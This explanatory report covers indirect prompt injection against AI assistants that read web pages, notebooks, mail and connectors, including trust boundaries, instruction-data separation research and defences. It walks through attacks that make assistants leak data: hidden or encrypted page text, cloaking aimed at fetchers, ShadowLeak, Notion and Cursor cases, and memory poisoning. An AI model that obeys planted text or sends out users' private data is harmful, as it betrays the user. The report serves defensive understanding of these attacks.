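# Data leakage from AI assistants that accept any web page as a source

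## What happens when a user gives an assistant a web page

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can read web pages. A user can attach a page to a research notebook, paste a link into a chat, or ask for a report and let the assistant find the pages itself. Each of these products uses a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model's context is everything it receives for one answer: the instructions of the provider (the company that runs the assistant, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic), the user's messages, facts the assistant has kept from earlier conversations (its memory), and the sources. A source is a web page or file that the user adds for the assistant to read.

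When a user adds a web page, its text goes into the same model input as the user's own documents, such as contracts or medical letters. Anyone can publish a web page, and an attacker can sometimes write one that gets the model to leak private information from those documents. Whether this works depends largely on which computer fetches the page, how much of the page's text reaches the model, and what else is in the input when the model answers.

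### One page through a notebook

Google's Gemini Notebook, called NotebookLM until July 2026 (Woodward, 2026, *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*), uses a model to answer questions from sources that the user collects in a notebook. By the time of the name change, it had more than 30 million individual users and 600,000 organisations, according to Engadget's *Google's NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*. Suppose a purchasing manager has imported three draft contracts from Google Drive into a notebook and wants to check a supplier's published terms against them. She copies the address of the supplier's page and pastes it into the notebook.

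Gemini Notebook lets users add almost anything as a source. Google's help page, *Add or discover new sources for your notebook*, lists web addresses alongside PDFs, Word files, images, audio and public YouTube videos. A free account can put 50 sources in a notebook, each up to 500,000 words. The conditions on a web address are technical (a page behind a paywall won't import, for instance), and none of them concerns who owns the site.

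A server at Google, rather than the manager's browser, then requests the page. The supplier's site therefore receives an anonymous visit, without any access she may have as a customer. The site's owner still controls what the server receives, and an owner who recognises the visitor can send it different text from what a person would see. Providers often make their visits easy to recognise. OpenAI, for example, publishes the label that its fetchers send and the internet addresses they use, so that webmasters can manage them.

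Google keeps only the text of a web page. It does not import images, embedded videos or linked pages, and a 2025 Google FAQ limited the import further, to visible text. This should remove many of the instructions that hostile or mischievous people plant in pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet-connected servers for instructions aimed at AI systems. They confirmed 15,387, about 70% of them in parts of a page that browsers never show, such as comments and metadata. Many of the rest were in the visible part of the page but disguised, for example with a near-zero font size, and whether those survive depends on how well the extractor identifies what a human reader would see. Reducing a page to plain text can also make models more likely to follow the planted instructions that remain.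 When Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing such instructions, compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure.

Google stores the text as a source, which it defines as "a copy or auto-synced version" of the original. Drive files sync every few minutes. Other sources stayed as they were when uploaded, according to an earlier edition of the help page preserved as The New School's *Add or Discover New Sources in NotebookLM*, and Google still describes automatic syncing only for Drive. The manager therefore most likely has the supplier's page as it stood on the day she pasted the address. Malicious text added to the page later would not reach her copy, but any that was already there would remain in it even after the owner repaired the original. By contrast, a Drive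 file can become malicious after she imports it. She needs only view access to import one, so the file may belong to somebody else, whose later edits would reach her notebook without any action on her part.

Now she asks whether the supplier's delivery terms conflict with her drafts. When a notebook has many sources, the product first finds the passages most relevant to the question and builds its answer from them, as Google's *Learn about Gemini Notebook* explains. According to the 2025 FAQ, this happens once the sources no longer fit in the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. Text is measured in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and Anthropic's developer documentation estimates about 2,500 tokens for an average web page and 125,000 for a research paper in PDF. Her contracts and one page will probably fit whole, so the model would receive the supplier's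 entire page alongside the entire contracts every time she asks a question, unless she deselects the page. In a large notebook, planted text reaches the model only when the search retrieves the passage that contains it.

The model writes an answer with citations to the passages it used, Google's server sends it to her browser, and the browser turns it into a formatted page. This last step affects security because a link or an image address in the answer can make the browser contact another server. Since the renaming, the notebook can also write and run code to analyse its sources when it answers a question.

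### Parties and boundaries

In this example the manager is the user and Google is the provider. Her employer is also a party, since it deploys the product and sets its limits. According to Google's privacy guide for customers of Workspace, its office suite for organisations, an administrator can switch Gemini Notebook on or off for everyone or for particular groups, and can restrict Drive files to keep them out of notebooks. Importing a Drive file creates a new copy, and the organisation's file-sharing and data-region settings do not apply to it. Gemini Notebook also does not work with Workspace's data loss prevention, the filter that checks mail and shared files for sensitive content.

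The attacker, meaning whoever plants the hostile text, may or may not be the site owner. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the 12,075 planted instructions they found in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, by who had introduced them. Site operators accounted for 80.6%, outside contributors such as people posting job advertisements for 17.6%, and users leaving comments for 1.8%. Most of these operators were probably not trying to steal anyone's contracts. Thousands of the instructions were meant to protect the site's content from AI systems or to unmask automated visitors, and about 1,500 were meant to improve somebody's reputation. The figures are good evidence of who is in a position to plant text, and they establish that a page on an honest owner's site can carry a stranger's instructions. They are poor evidence of how often anyone uses planted text to steal.

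In this technique, called indirect prompt injection, someone who is neither the user nor the provider plants instructions in content the model reads. It can work because the model receives everyone's text together, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from source material. Exfiltration is the transfer of private data to someone who should not have it. Many injections involve no exfiltration; the supplier's page might only slant the comparison in the supplier's favour. To leak data, the attacker needs an entry point, where the planted text gets in, and an exit, where the data gets out.

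A trust boundary is a point in a system where data passes between parties that deserve different degrees of trust, and where the system should check that data. In the manager's case, data crosses one boundary when Google's server fetches the page from the supplier's site. It crosses another when the answer goes from Google's server to her browser, and possibly on to other people's servers. The problem arises between these two boundaries, because the supplier's page and the contracts are stored as separate items that she can select one by one, but nothing enforces that separation once they enter the context.

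*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) concerns agents, which are assistants that can act through tools such as mail or payments. Its threat model places the application and its tools inside the trust boundary and the language model outside, as "an untrusted parser and planner" of text that an attacker may have written. The attacker "controls content, not code". An application that carries out whatever the model proposes then becomes what security engineers call a confused deputy, a component that an outsider induces to misuse its authority. After the assistant fetches a page, the stranger may have influenced anything the model writes, including the links in the manager's answer.

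### Assistants that open pages themselves

When a user pastes a link or asks a question in a chat assistant, a server fetches the page during the conversation and adds its text directly to the context. In the version Anthropic sells to developers, Claude decides when to fetch a page, and the server retrieves the full text. The tool does not run JavaScript, so it misses any text that scripts add to the page. It also caches results, so a later request may return an older copy. To guard against exfiltration, Claude can open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. Those include addresses in search results and in pages it has fetched, so one page can still lead to another that the user never named.

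ChatGPT also visits pages when a user's question calls for it. OpenAI notes that robots.txt, the file in which a site asks automated visitors to keep out, may not apply to these visits because a user initiated them. Some workplace versions do not fetch the live page. Gemini in Gmail and Docs searches Google's own index of the web, and OpenAI offers eligible workspaces a search that uses pages it has already indexed or cached. The site then receives no request when the user asks, but the cached copy can still contain planted text, as OpenAI explains in *Lockdown Mode*, its guide to a restricted setting.

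For longer work, ChatGPT has Projects, which store files, pasted text, and links to Google Drive files or Slack channels. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* does not list web addresses among the supported links. Web text can still enter a project if the user pastes it in or saves one of ChatGPT's answers as a source for later chats. A saved answer influenced by a hostile page would remain in the project after the conversation in which the page was open.

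Users of deep-research tools no longer choose most of the sources themselves. The tool inside Gemini Notebook can browse up to hundreds of websites, write a report, and offer the pages for import, all at once if the user wants. A manager who might check one supplier's address before pasting it won't check three hundred. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a tool that by default can use the public web and the user's uploads. It can also use connectors, which let the assistant read the user's other accounts, such as Google Drive or SharePoint. Eligible connectors are available automatically where permissions allow. The user can edit the research plan and limit the search to named sites. The tool can only read from connected accounts, so it can't alter a file or send a message through them, but a private file can still end up in the same context as strangers' pages.

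Google's server visits the supplier's site anonymously, whereas an AI browser, or an assistant inside an ordinary browser, can work in sessions where the user has already signed in. OpenAI shut down its own browser, Atlas, on 9 August 2026 and moved its functions into an extension for Google's Chrome. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*, the extension can read the user's open tabs, can fill in forms and send messages in a mode called Work, and can operate signed-in sites such as Gmail and Salesforce with permission. One use OpenAI suggests is reading an internal dashboard. Gemini in Chrome collects the addresses and contents of the tabs the user selects, which by default include the tab in view once she turns sharing on. Anthropic has a Chrome extension for Claude and a browser inside its desktop app.

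ChatGPT Work can also use a browser that runs on OpenAI's computers. Since 25 August 2026, that browser has been able to sign in to websites. The agent stops at the login page and the user types the password into a form. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI says the model never sees the password, but the signed-in session stays on OpenAI's machine afterwards. Willison (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, found that Work, unlike ordinary ChatGPT chats, runs code with internet access, apparently to any site by default, and keeps files from one session to the next.

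The main check on these powers that a user will notice is a permission prompt. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the cloud browser's default is "Always ask" before the agent uses a website, and that consequential actions need a separate confirmation. In the Chrome extension, OpenAI bases the prompt on the site's host name. People can sensibly judge a site by its host name, but the name doesn't show who wrote a given paragraph, and a job board or forum the user rightly trusts is full of other people's text. OpenAI advises users of its desktop browser to "treat website content as untrusted".

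### What the provider keeps

People who hesitate to give documents to an AI assistant are often worried about the provider itself. By design, the provider receives everything the assistant handles, and its terms govern what it keeps. Google does not train Gemini Notebook on a personal user's material unless the user sends feedback, in which case Google may review the whole exchange, including uploads. It promises Workspace customers that it won't train on their material or have people review it. It discards their notebook prompts when the session ends but keeps the uploaded files. OpenAI may train on project material from personal accounts unless the user has turned off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. In a shared project, it may do so only if the owner and every contributor have the setting on. By default, it does not train on material from business workspaces.

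None of these settings hinders an outside attacker. If a manager has switched training off, the same contracts are still in the context when the assistant reads a hostile page. Google assures Workspace customers that what they type to Gemini stays within the organisation, and that "no content is shared unless a user in your organization explicitly does so". That may well be true of Google's own conduct, but a prompt injection tries to make the assistant send content out without any user deciding to share it.

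According to Anthropic's documentation, the basic version of its fetch tool qualifies for zero data retention, meaning Anthropic does not store a customer's data after returning the answer. However, the publisher of a website may keep any parameters in the address that Claude requests, which are the extra text that can follow the main part of a web address, and Anthropic has no control over that copy.

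## Why text on a web page can act as a command

When the purchasing manager asks whether the supplier's delivery terms conflict with her drafts, everything in the context reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. The model writes its answer one token at a time, predicting each from everything before it. Her question and a sentence on the supplier's page affect the prediction through the same calculation, no part of which deals only with commands. If the model follows her and ignores instructions from the supplier, that is because Google trained it to.

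### Labels the model learns to respect

Providers' software inserts role labels into the context. These short markers show where the user's message, the assistant's reply and text from a tool, such as a fetched web page, begin. In training, the model sees many examples in which it should carry out instructions that follow the user's label but use text that follows the tool's label only as information. The labels are tokens in the same sequence as the text they mark, and the model's tendency to follow them is learned.

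Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, found a way to measure the strength of that habit. They describe a model *g* with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. They then compare its answers when a short request *x* stands in the data with its answers when the same request stands in the instructions:

sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

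Here *s* is the task, *d* is the data, D measures how much two sets of likely answers differ, and E averages over many examples. The words are in the same order both times, and only the side of the boundary that *x* is on changes. The score therefore measures how much the boundary affects the model's answers, and it would be zero for a model that joined its two inputs into one text.

"Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data? And What Do We Even Mean By That?" tests models on 9,160 examples, each with a word that reveals whether the model has followed an instruction in text it was only meant to process. In one example, the model has to judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and the passage ends with a request for the name for a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the answer, the model has carried out that request. None of the tested models achieved high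 separation between instructions and data. Those models are now old, but the test remains useful because it involves no attack. The paper's example of a simulated mail assistant involves no attack either. The assistant had instructions never to act on requests found in emails, but when a colleague's friendly message asked the reader to confirm receipt, it sent the confirmation. Greshake et al. (2023), which the paper credits with first describing the problem, had already shown what happens when someone exploits it on purpose.

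Such tests show that a model ignored the boundary, but not why. It might fail to register the label, or register it and comply anyway. To find out, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise role labels from a model's internal activity. They trained it on identical passages of web text wrapped in each of five role labels, so it could learn only the effect of the label. They then gave four models messages written by real users but labelled as tool output. The probe rated the text 76% to 88% likely to be a user's and never more than 20% likely to be a tool's, which shows that the way the text was written outweighed its label.

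They also planted one fixed command, to send out a private file, in random web pages that an agent had to summarise. Across 212 templates they varied only the words around the command, and some templates stated that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group whose commands the probe rated least like a user's message, and 70% of the time in the group rated most like one. The probe rated each command before the model had written anything. This is good evidence that the four models they probed fail to register the label. All four are openly available and of moderate size, and larger commercial models may rely on labels more.

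### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers dealt with a similar confusion long ago. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a clinic's website looks up patients by surname, and builds each command by pasting the visitor's text into a line of SQL. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can change the command and perhaps read every record. This attack is called SQL injection, and developers prevent it with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the surname separately. The database treats whatever fills the gap as a value to search for, even if it looks like SQL.

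The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned developers that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that a database handles commands and data differently, whereas in a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can mark web text as data, train the model to give priority to real instructions, or screen the text for attacks, but he says all of these methods try to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not have.

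Another difficulty is that the supplier's page has to influence the answer to be worth adding, whereas a surname can be kept from affecting how a database works without any loss. Some sentences on the page will be legitimate commands, such as a clause telling customers to report damage within seven days. The model has to understand that clause as an instruction to customers in order to compare it with the contracts, but must not act on it.

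Some researchers are trying to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE (2025)* proposes a model that represents each word differently depending on which of the two it belongs to. An ordinary model represents the word the same way in both and has to infer its role from context. An application usually knows which text it fetched from the web, so it could mark that text reliably, and a page's author could not forge the marking by writing like a user. The model would still have to learn what to do with marked text, whereas a database needs no training to treat a surname as data.

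### The confused deputy

David C prefers to treat the assistant as an "inherently confusable deputy". *The Confused Deputy*, by Hardy, describes the original case, a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler turns programmers' code into something a computer can run. This one had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, but the directory also held Tymshare's billing file. Users could choose a file to receive debugging output, and one chose the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

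The user had no right to access the billing file and supplied only its name. Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two parties, its owner and whoever was running it, and had no way to specify which authority it was using. The remedy was to make users pass the permission along with the name, so a user without access to the billing file would have no permission to pass.

An assistant is in a similar position. It has the manager's authority to read her contracts and, in some products, to open web addresses or send mail. The supplier has none of that authority but can write text that affects how the assistant uses it. Hardy's remedy worked because the compiler's two jobs were distinct, so its programmers could attach the right permission to each. But once the supplier's text has influenced what a model proposes to do, no one can tell from the proposal whether it carries out the manager's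 wishes or the supplier's.

That is why David C advises developers to limit the damage a confused assistant can do, and to drop the idea if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The post endorses a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should fall to that party's level. Applied strictly, the rule would keep the manager's contracts away from any model that had read the supplier's page, which would also prevent the comparison she wants.

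### Reading, believing and obeying

A user who adds a web page wants the assistant to read it, but that doesn't mean she believes it or wants the assistant to obey it. People also add documents because they doubt them, such as an opposing lawyer's letter or an email that looks like a scam. The manager's notebook holds her drafts next to terms that may contradict them, and an assistant that accepted every source as true would have to accept both. She has even less reason to want the assistant to obey the page. She probably hasn't read every line, so she can't have agreed to whatever instructions it contains, and the supplier has no right to direct an assistant that works for her.

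OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, ranks instructions by who issued them. Web pages, other tool output and quoted text have no authority unless someone with authority delegates it to them. OpenAI acknowledges that the models in its products do not yet fully behave this way.

Belief is harder to withhold, because the user often wants the assistant to rely on what a page states. If the manager asks what the supplier charges for express delivery, the supplier's page is the right place to look. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents (2026)* points out that a model therefore cannot identify hostile text by checking whether the text changed its behaviour, since legitimate evidence changes its behaviour too. It is more sensible to limit belief by subject, because the supplier's page is good evidence of the supplier's prices but no evidence of what the manager's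 employer has authorised.

Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow a page's instructions. Programmers, for example, routinely ask an agent to install software by following its README, the file of set-up instructions that comes with it. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, took 500 real READMEs, added instructions to send out private files, and gave samples to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7. In the most successful conditions, the agent sent the file out in up to 85% of runs. Direct commands worked best, while the agent often skipped softer suggestions as optional. It was much more likely to refuse when told to email the file to someone. Newer models have since replaced Sonnet 3.7, so the 85% should not be read as a current rate. The difficulty remains, because the user did ask the agent to follow a stranger's instructions.

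In such a case the user gives the page authority for one purpose. A request to install the software covers the steps needed for installation but does not permit the agent to send her files elsewhere. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety (2026)*, a set of tests for agents that operate a computer, applies a similar standard. In several tasks the user asks the agent to follow a README, and the agent fails if it runs the accompanying script without first reviewing the code. Asking the user to check the README herself would probably catch less. Kao and colleagues gave 15 people three READMEs each and asked for comments on clarity, and none identified a planted instruction. The reviewers had not been told to look for attacks, so a deliberate security check might find more.

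OpenAI gives a similar example in which a user asks the assistant to apply the new security procedures on the company's wiki, which an attacker has altered. The assistant should notice that it is odd for an IT department to want two-factor authentication switched off, and ask before doing anything. Pasting raises a different problem, because OpenAI's rules treat unquoted text in the user's own message as the user's instructions. A stranger's page therefore gains that authority when the user pastes it without quotation marks. Here too, OpenAI says the assistant should ask when it is unclear where an instruction came from.

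Asking the user works when the planted instruction looks out of place. *The Long Con on the Web (2026)* tests instructions written to look like the next step of the job. In one case, an agent is settling a travel expense claim, and a page states that the finance department must first send the travel agency a letter confirming an advance payment. The letter is unnecessary because the company's internal approval has already completed the claim. However, sending an email is an ordinary action for the agent, and the page cites deadlines and policies that the agent cannot check. An agent that refused to take orders from web pages could still send the letter because it believed the false statement about what the claim required. The better safeguard is to check such statements against something the page's author did not write, in this case the company's own approval process.

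### When the user and the model see different pages

Looking at a page before adding it helps only if the model receives the same page, and an attacker can arrange for the model to receive different content.

The simplest method is to write instructions in text that the browser does not show. Most of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were hidden this way. *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, by the browser company Brave, describes a test of Mozilla's Tabstack, a service that browses the web for AI agents. Brave's researchers asked Tabstack to summarise a page on which they had written invisible instructions. Tabstack went to a form on another site, entered the conversation history and submitted it. In its recorded reasoning, Tabstack treated these steps as part of producing the summary. Brave reported the problem on 13 May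 2026, and Mozilla confirmed a fix on 1 June.

A site that recognises an AI provider's fetcher can also send it a page that no person receives. The user could open the same address and inspect the page's code without finding the hostile text, because that text never reached her computer. This works best against assistants that fetch pages from the provider's servers, since a browser extension that reads her open tab gets the copy her browser received.

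Custom fonts can reverse the deception, so that the user sees hostile text while the assistant reads harmless text. A font determines which shape the browser draws for each character, and a custom font can draw shapes unrelated to the characters in the page's code. Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, built a page whose code contained video game fan fiction and apparent gibberish. On screen, the font turned the gibberish into readable instructions that would have given an attacker control of the visitor's computer, while the fan fiction shrank to a single pixel in the background colour. In December 2025 Paz asked 11 assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whether the page was safe. None of them detected the threat, and by Paz's account only Microsoft has fully fixed the problem.

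The LayerX page puts the user at risk because she may follow its instructions, relying on her assistant's assurance that they are safe. The page contains no commands to the model. The test covered only assistants that read a page's code without rendering it. An assistant that worked from an image of the finished page would at least have had the same view as the user.

Encryption hides instructions from the provider's filters as well as from the user. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes an attack on xAI's assistant, Grok, that used a web page containing encrypted instructions and what was needed to decrypt them. A filter that classifies text cannot read such instructions without decrypting them first. When a user asked for a summary of the page, Grok decrypted them in the sandbox where it executes code. The instructions then appeared in its context as the output of its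 own program, and Grok followed them. It sent out the user's name, rough location, subscription tier and prompts from the conversation without warning the user or asking for confirmation.

Adversa AI says the attack works because the model gives more weight to the output of its own code than to text from a web page. It did not test this separately, but the explanation fits Ye and colleagues' measurements, since the model again responded to how the text appeared rather than who wrote it. Adversa AI sells protection for coding agents and gives no success rate for Grok. It reported the attack to xAI on 3 June 2026 and could still reproduce it on 19 August. The attack still worked on 20 August, when Ars Technica published *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026).

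### From crude commands to social engineering

The first planted instructions were direct orders. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes how somebody could edit a Wikipedia article to include orders to visiting AI agents, which models often obeyed if they hadn't been trained against this. Models have since become better at resisting such orders, and OpenAI finds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with a plausible story. *SoK (2026)*, a survey of prompt injection techniques, also distinguishes plain commands from those that an attacker presents as a natural step in the user's task.

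OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported to it in 2025. The email reads as a follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring, with a to-do list. Further down, the writer tells the recipient's assistant that it has full authorisation to find an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". The user had asked ChatGPT's deep-research tool to search the day's emails for information about a new employee process. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time.

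OpenAI does not name the researchers, but the email matches the one in *ShadowLeak* (2025), a report by the security company Radware on ChatGPT connected to Gmail. The instructions for the assistant were in text the recipient would not notice, such as white letters on a white background. Nobody had to open the email, because the connector brought it into the context when the user asked about her inbox. Radware's account of the success rate differs slightly from OpenAI's, in that a simple instruction worked about half the time and results improved considerably once the researchers added urgency and an address that looked like a compliance service. Neither company states how many trials it ran, so 50% is a rough figure.

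The writer of the email pre-empted objections the assistant might have raised by presenting the request as authorised and, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, describing the employee's data as public. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August. Radware had seen no sign of its use in a real attack.

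OpenAI gives no counts to support its account of a shift away from blunt commands, which still work in some places. Brave's researchers, for example, planted blunt instructions for Tabstack in 2026. The account probably holds best for attacks on the major assistants, whose makers have already trained them to resist such commands.

Persuasive attacks also make filtering harder. A list of forbidden phrases was never much use because, as David C notes, an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Some companies now sell "AI firewalls", classifiers that sort incoming text into malicious and normal. OpenAI finds that these usually miss fully developed attacks, because detecting one means detecting a lie, often without the facts that would expose it. OpenAI compares the assistant to a customer service employee who can issue refunds. Some callers will deceive the employee, so the company's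 computer system limits the refunds the employee can give.

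## How accepting any web page widens the attack surface

A system's attack surface is all the places where an outsider can try to influence it or take something out of it. When an assistant accepts any web page, everyone who can publish a page gains a way to put text in front of the model. How much they can do with that text depends on the product's other features, because a deceived assistant can leak only data it can read, and only through channels its provider has left open.

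### The lethal trifecta

Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three capabilities in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could control, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. He argues that an attacker can easily trick an assistant with all three into collecting the private data and sending it out.

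Once a purchasing manager pastes a supplier's web address into the notebook that holds her contracts, the model can read both private data and text written by an outsider. An attacker also needs a way to get the data out, which exists if her browser will contact an address that the model wrote into its answer, for instance to load an image. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the theft. If the notebook held no contracts, there would be little worth stealing. If she left out the supplier's page, the model would read nothing hostile, unless one of the contracts also came from a stranger. If the data had no way out, planted text could still slant any comparison the model makes, but the contracts would not leak.

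Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025 in which data-stealing attacks affected well-known products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, mostly by blocking the route through which data could leave. He is less hopeful about users who connect tools from different companies, because no vendor can protect them. Sometimes a single tool is enough to make an attack possible. One connector for GitHub, where programmers store code, could read public reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish its changes where an attacker could see them.

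Meta later based a design rule for agents, the Rule of Two, on a similar three-part test. Such a yes-or-no test is easy to apply but crude. It gives the same result whether a notebook holds one supplier's page or 300, and whether it holds a shopping list or a medical file. Willison's trifecta also leaves out attacks that don't steal data, such as a command to delete the user's files.

### From entry point to exit

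OpenAI traces attack paths through ChatGPT by looking for ways to influence the assistant and for capabilities that become dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or using a tool. An attack needs one of each, and it can steal private data only if the model has access to that data.

A product with three entry points and two exits has six possible paths, and a third exit raises that to nine. A feature can therefore look harmless when engineers review it alone and still be dangerous in the finished product. Showing images in answers, for example, does no damage in a chat that takes in no text from strangers. Engineers can judge a feature better by asking what it adds to an attacker's ability to write into the context, reach private data, or send that data out.

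### Collecting, sharing and finding sources

A notebook with 50 sources, the limit on a free Gemini Notebook account, may contain text from 50 strangers. Each added page gives at least one more person a chance to write into the context, though it does not create a new way for data to leave. One hostile page can reach every other source that the model reads with it. If the manager keeps three suppliers' pages and contracts in one notebook, any of those suppliers could plant text that tries to extract its competitors' prices. A separate notebook for each supplier would prevent that, but she could no longer compare the suppliers in one question.

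Sharing a notebook increases the number of people who can add a hostile page. If the manager's colleagues can add sources, a page one of them carelessly picks ends up in the same context as her contracts. The planted text may then take effect when another colleague, who has never seen the page, asks a question. It can also reach everything any member has contributed.

In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes an attack of this kind that Abi Raghuram demonstrated in September 2025 on Notion 3.0, a workspace where teams keep documents and databases. The attack used a PDF containing white text on a white background. When a user asked Notion's agent to summarise the PDF, the agent opened a list of clients, joined their names and revenue into one string, put the string into a web address, and passed that address to its search tool. The attacker's server then recorded the request.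 Any member who asked for a summary could expose the whole team's data.

When users add pages by hand, an attacker has to persuade someone to add a malicious one. Automatic source discovery removes that step, because the attacker only has to publish a page that ranks well for something the assistant is likely to look up. It can also create a way for data to leak, since tools that search and fetch pages send requests to outside servers.

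*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical engineering firm whose agent searches the web for gear suppliers and finds a fake supplier directory. To test the scenario, the researchers built an agent with one tool that queried an internal knowledge base, which held a secret about a fictional Project Alpha, and another that retrieved text from websites. They sent the agent straight to their own blog post to keep the experiment simple, so the results don't show how hard it is to get an agent to find a hostile page.

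The post was an excerpt from Wikipedia with instructions in white text on a white background. When the user asked for a summary, these instructions directed the agent to look up the secret, put it into a web address and open that address. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the secret left the company's system. For each model, they combined 89 attack templates with 12 versions of the wording, including the original, and ran each of the 1,068 combinations once. The agent had no defences beyond the model's own training.

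Attack success rates varied widely between models. xAI's Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4% of runs, the largest Qwen3 model in 28.3%, Claude 3 Haiku in 6.0% and GPT-4.1 nano in 1.2%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano never leaked it. Larger models were not reliably safer. Rall and colleagues attribute the differences to the providers' training, in particular OpenAI's practice of training models on conflicts between higher- and lower-priority instructions.

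Disguising the attack mostly weakened it. The original wording worked best, succeeding in more than 12% of runs across all models. Encoding it in Base64, which had once been effective, rarely succeeded. Several of the most effective templates had been public since 2023.

All of these models are now old, so the ranking is a poor guide to current products. The zeros may also understate the risk, because the researchers used the same set of attacks on every model and tried each one once. They note that repeated attempts with slight changes would probably succeed more often. An attacker who knew which model a company used could also drop the templates that fail on it, and would then do better than the average for all 1,068.

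### Refetched pages and stored memories

When a product fetches a page again, either by syncing it or by opening it in each conversation, the site's owner can publish a harmless version and alter it later, as the owner of a shared Drive file can. Someone who breaks into a legitimate site could also reach people who added its pages months earlier. The site's owner can tell from each new request that an assistant is still using the page.

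Refetching can help the user too, because planted text sometimes disappears. When Khodayari and colleagues reopened pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions they had identified in page bodies were gone. Most planted text lasts longer, though. The researchers also looked up archived copies of the pages that contained such instructions in October 2025. Of the copies they found, 93% of those from three months earlier and 66% of those from a year earlier already contained planted instructions.

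When an assistant has memory, text from one conversation can affect later ones. A page may influence an answer weeks after the user closed it, and a new conversation can contain private facts even if the user attaches nothing.

Microsoft (2026) found companies already using memory this way to promote themselves. They put a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites, which opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 real businesses, in industries including health and finance. Free tools generate the links, so a company can add the button by installing a plugin.

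This method bypasses a model's training to distrust web pages, because the instruction arrives as the user's own message. Microsoft warns that instructions hidden in a web page or document can also alter an assistant's memory, although the attempts it observed used links. It counted those attempts but does not report how many people clicked the links or how many assistants saved the instruction. It also says that some attacks people had reported against Copilot, its own assistant, no longer work.

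The companies wanted recommendations and did not steal data. But Microsoft points out that an assistant that has learned to trust a site may also trust comments that strangers leave on the site's articles.

Attackers can also target an assistant's memory. In July 2026, Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul that extracted a user's name, home city and employer from Claude, whose memory holds details of past conversations. Paul's site showed the hostile text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude's page fetcher. The data leaked through a gap, since closed, in Anthropic's rules on which addresses Claude may open.

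### Connectors, files and code

Connectors give the assistant more private data to read, and they also give attackers more entry points. Anyone who knows the manager's email address can put text in her mailbox, and anyone can write to a company's customer support. In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, Willison describes an attack through customer support that Zenity Labs demonstrated. Many companies automatically turn support emails into tickets in Jira, a program for tracking tasks. When a developer asked the coding assistant Cursor to look into such a ticket, Cursor could follow instructions hidden in it, search the company's code for an access token and send the token to the attacker's website. Models often refuse to steal credentials, so Zenity described what the token looked like without calling it a token.

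A connected account also makes a hostile web page more dangerous. In October 2025, Brave's researchers published a test of Fellou, an AI browser. Directing it to their page was enough to make it open the user's Gmail, read the title of a recent email and put that title into a web address on a site they had chosen. A browser with a signed-in mail account therefore gives an attacker much the same opportunity as a mail connector, even if the user never set one up.

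If an assistant has file access, planted text can expose files on the user's computer that she never attached. *Takedown* (2025), a study of coding agents, describes one with a tool that could fetch web pages without the user's approval. An attacker could use that tool to send out anything in the agent's context, which by default included the contents of open files. Because the agent could also read other files, the attacker could steal any file on the machine.

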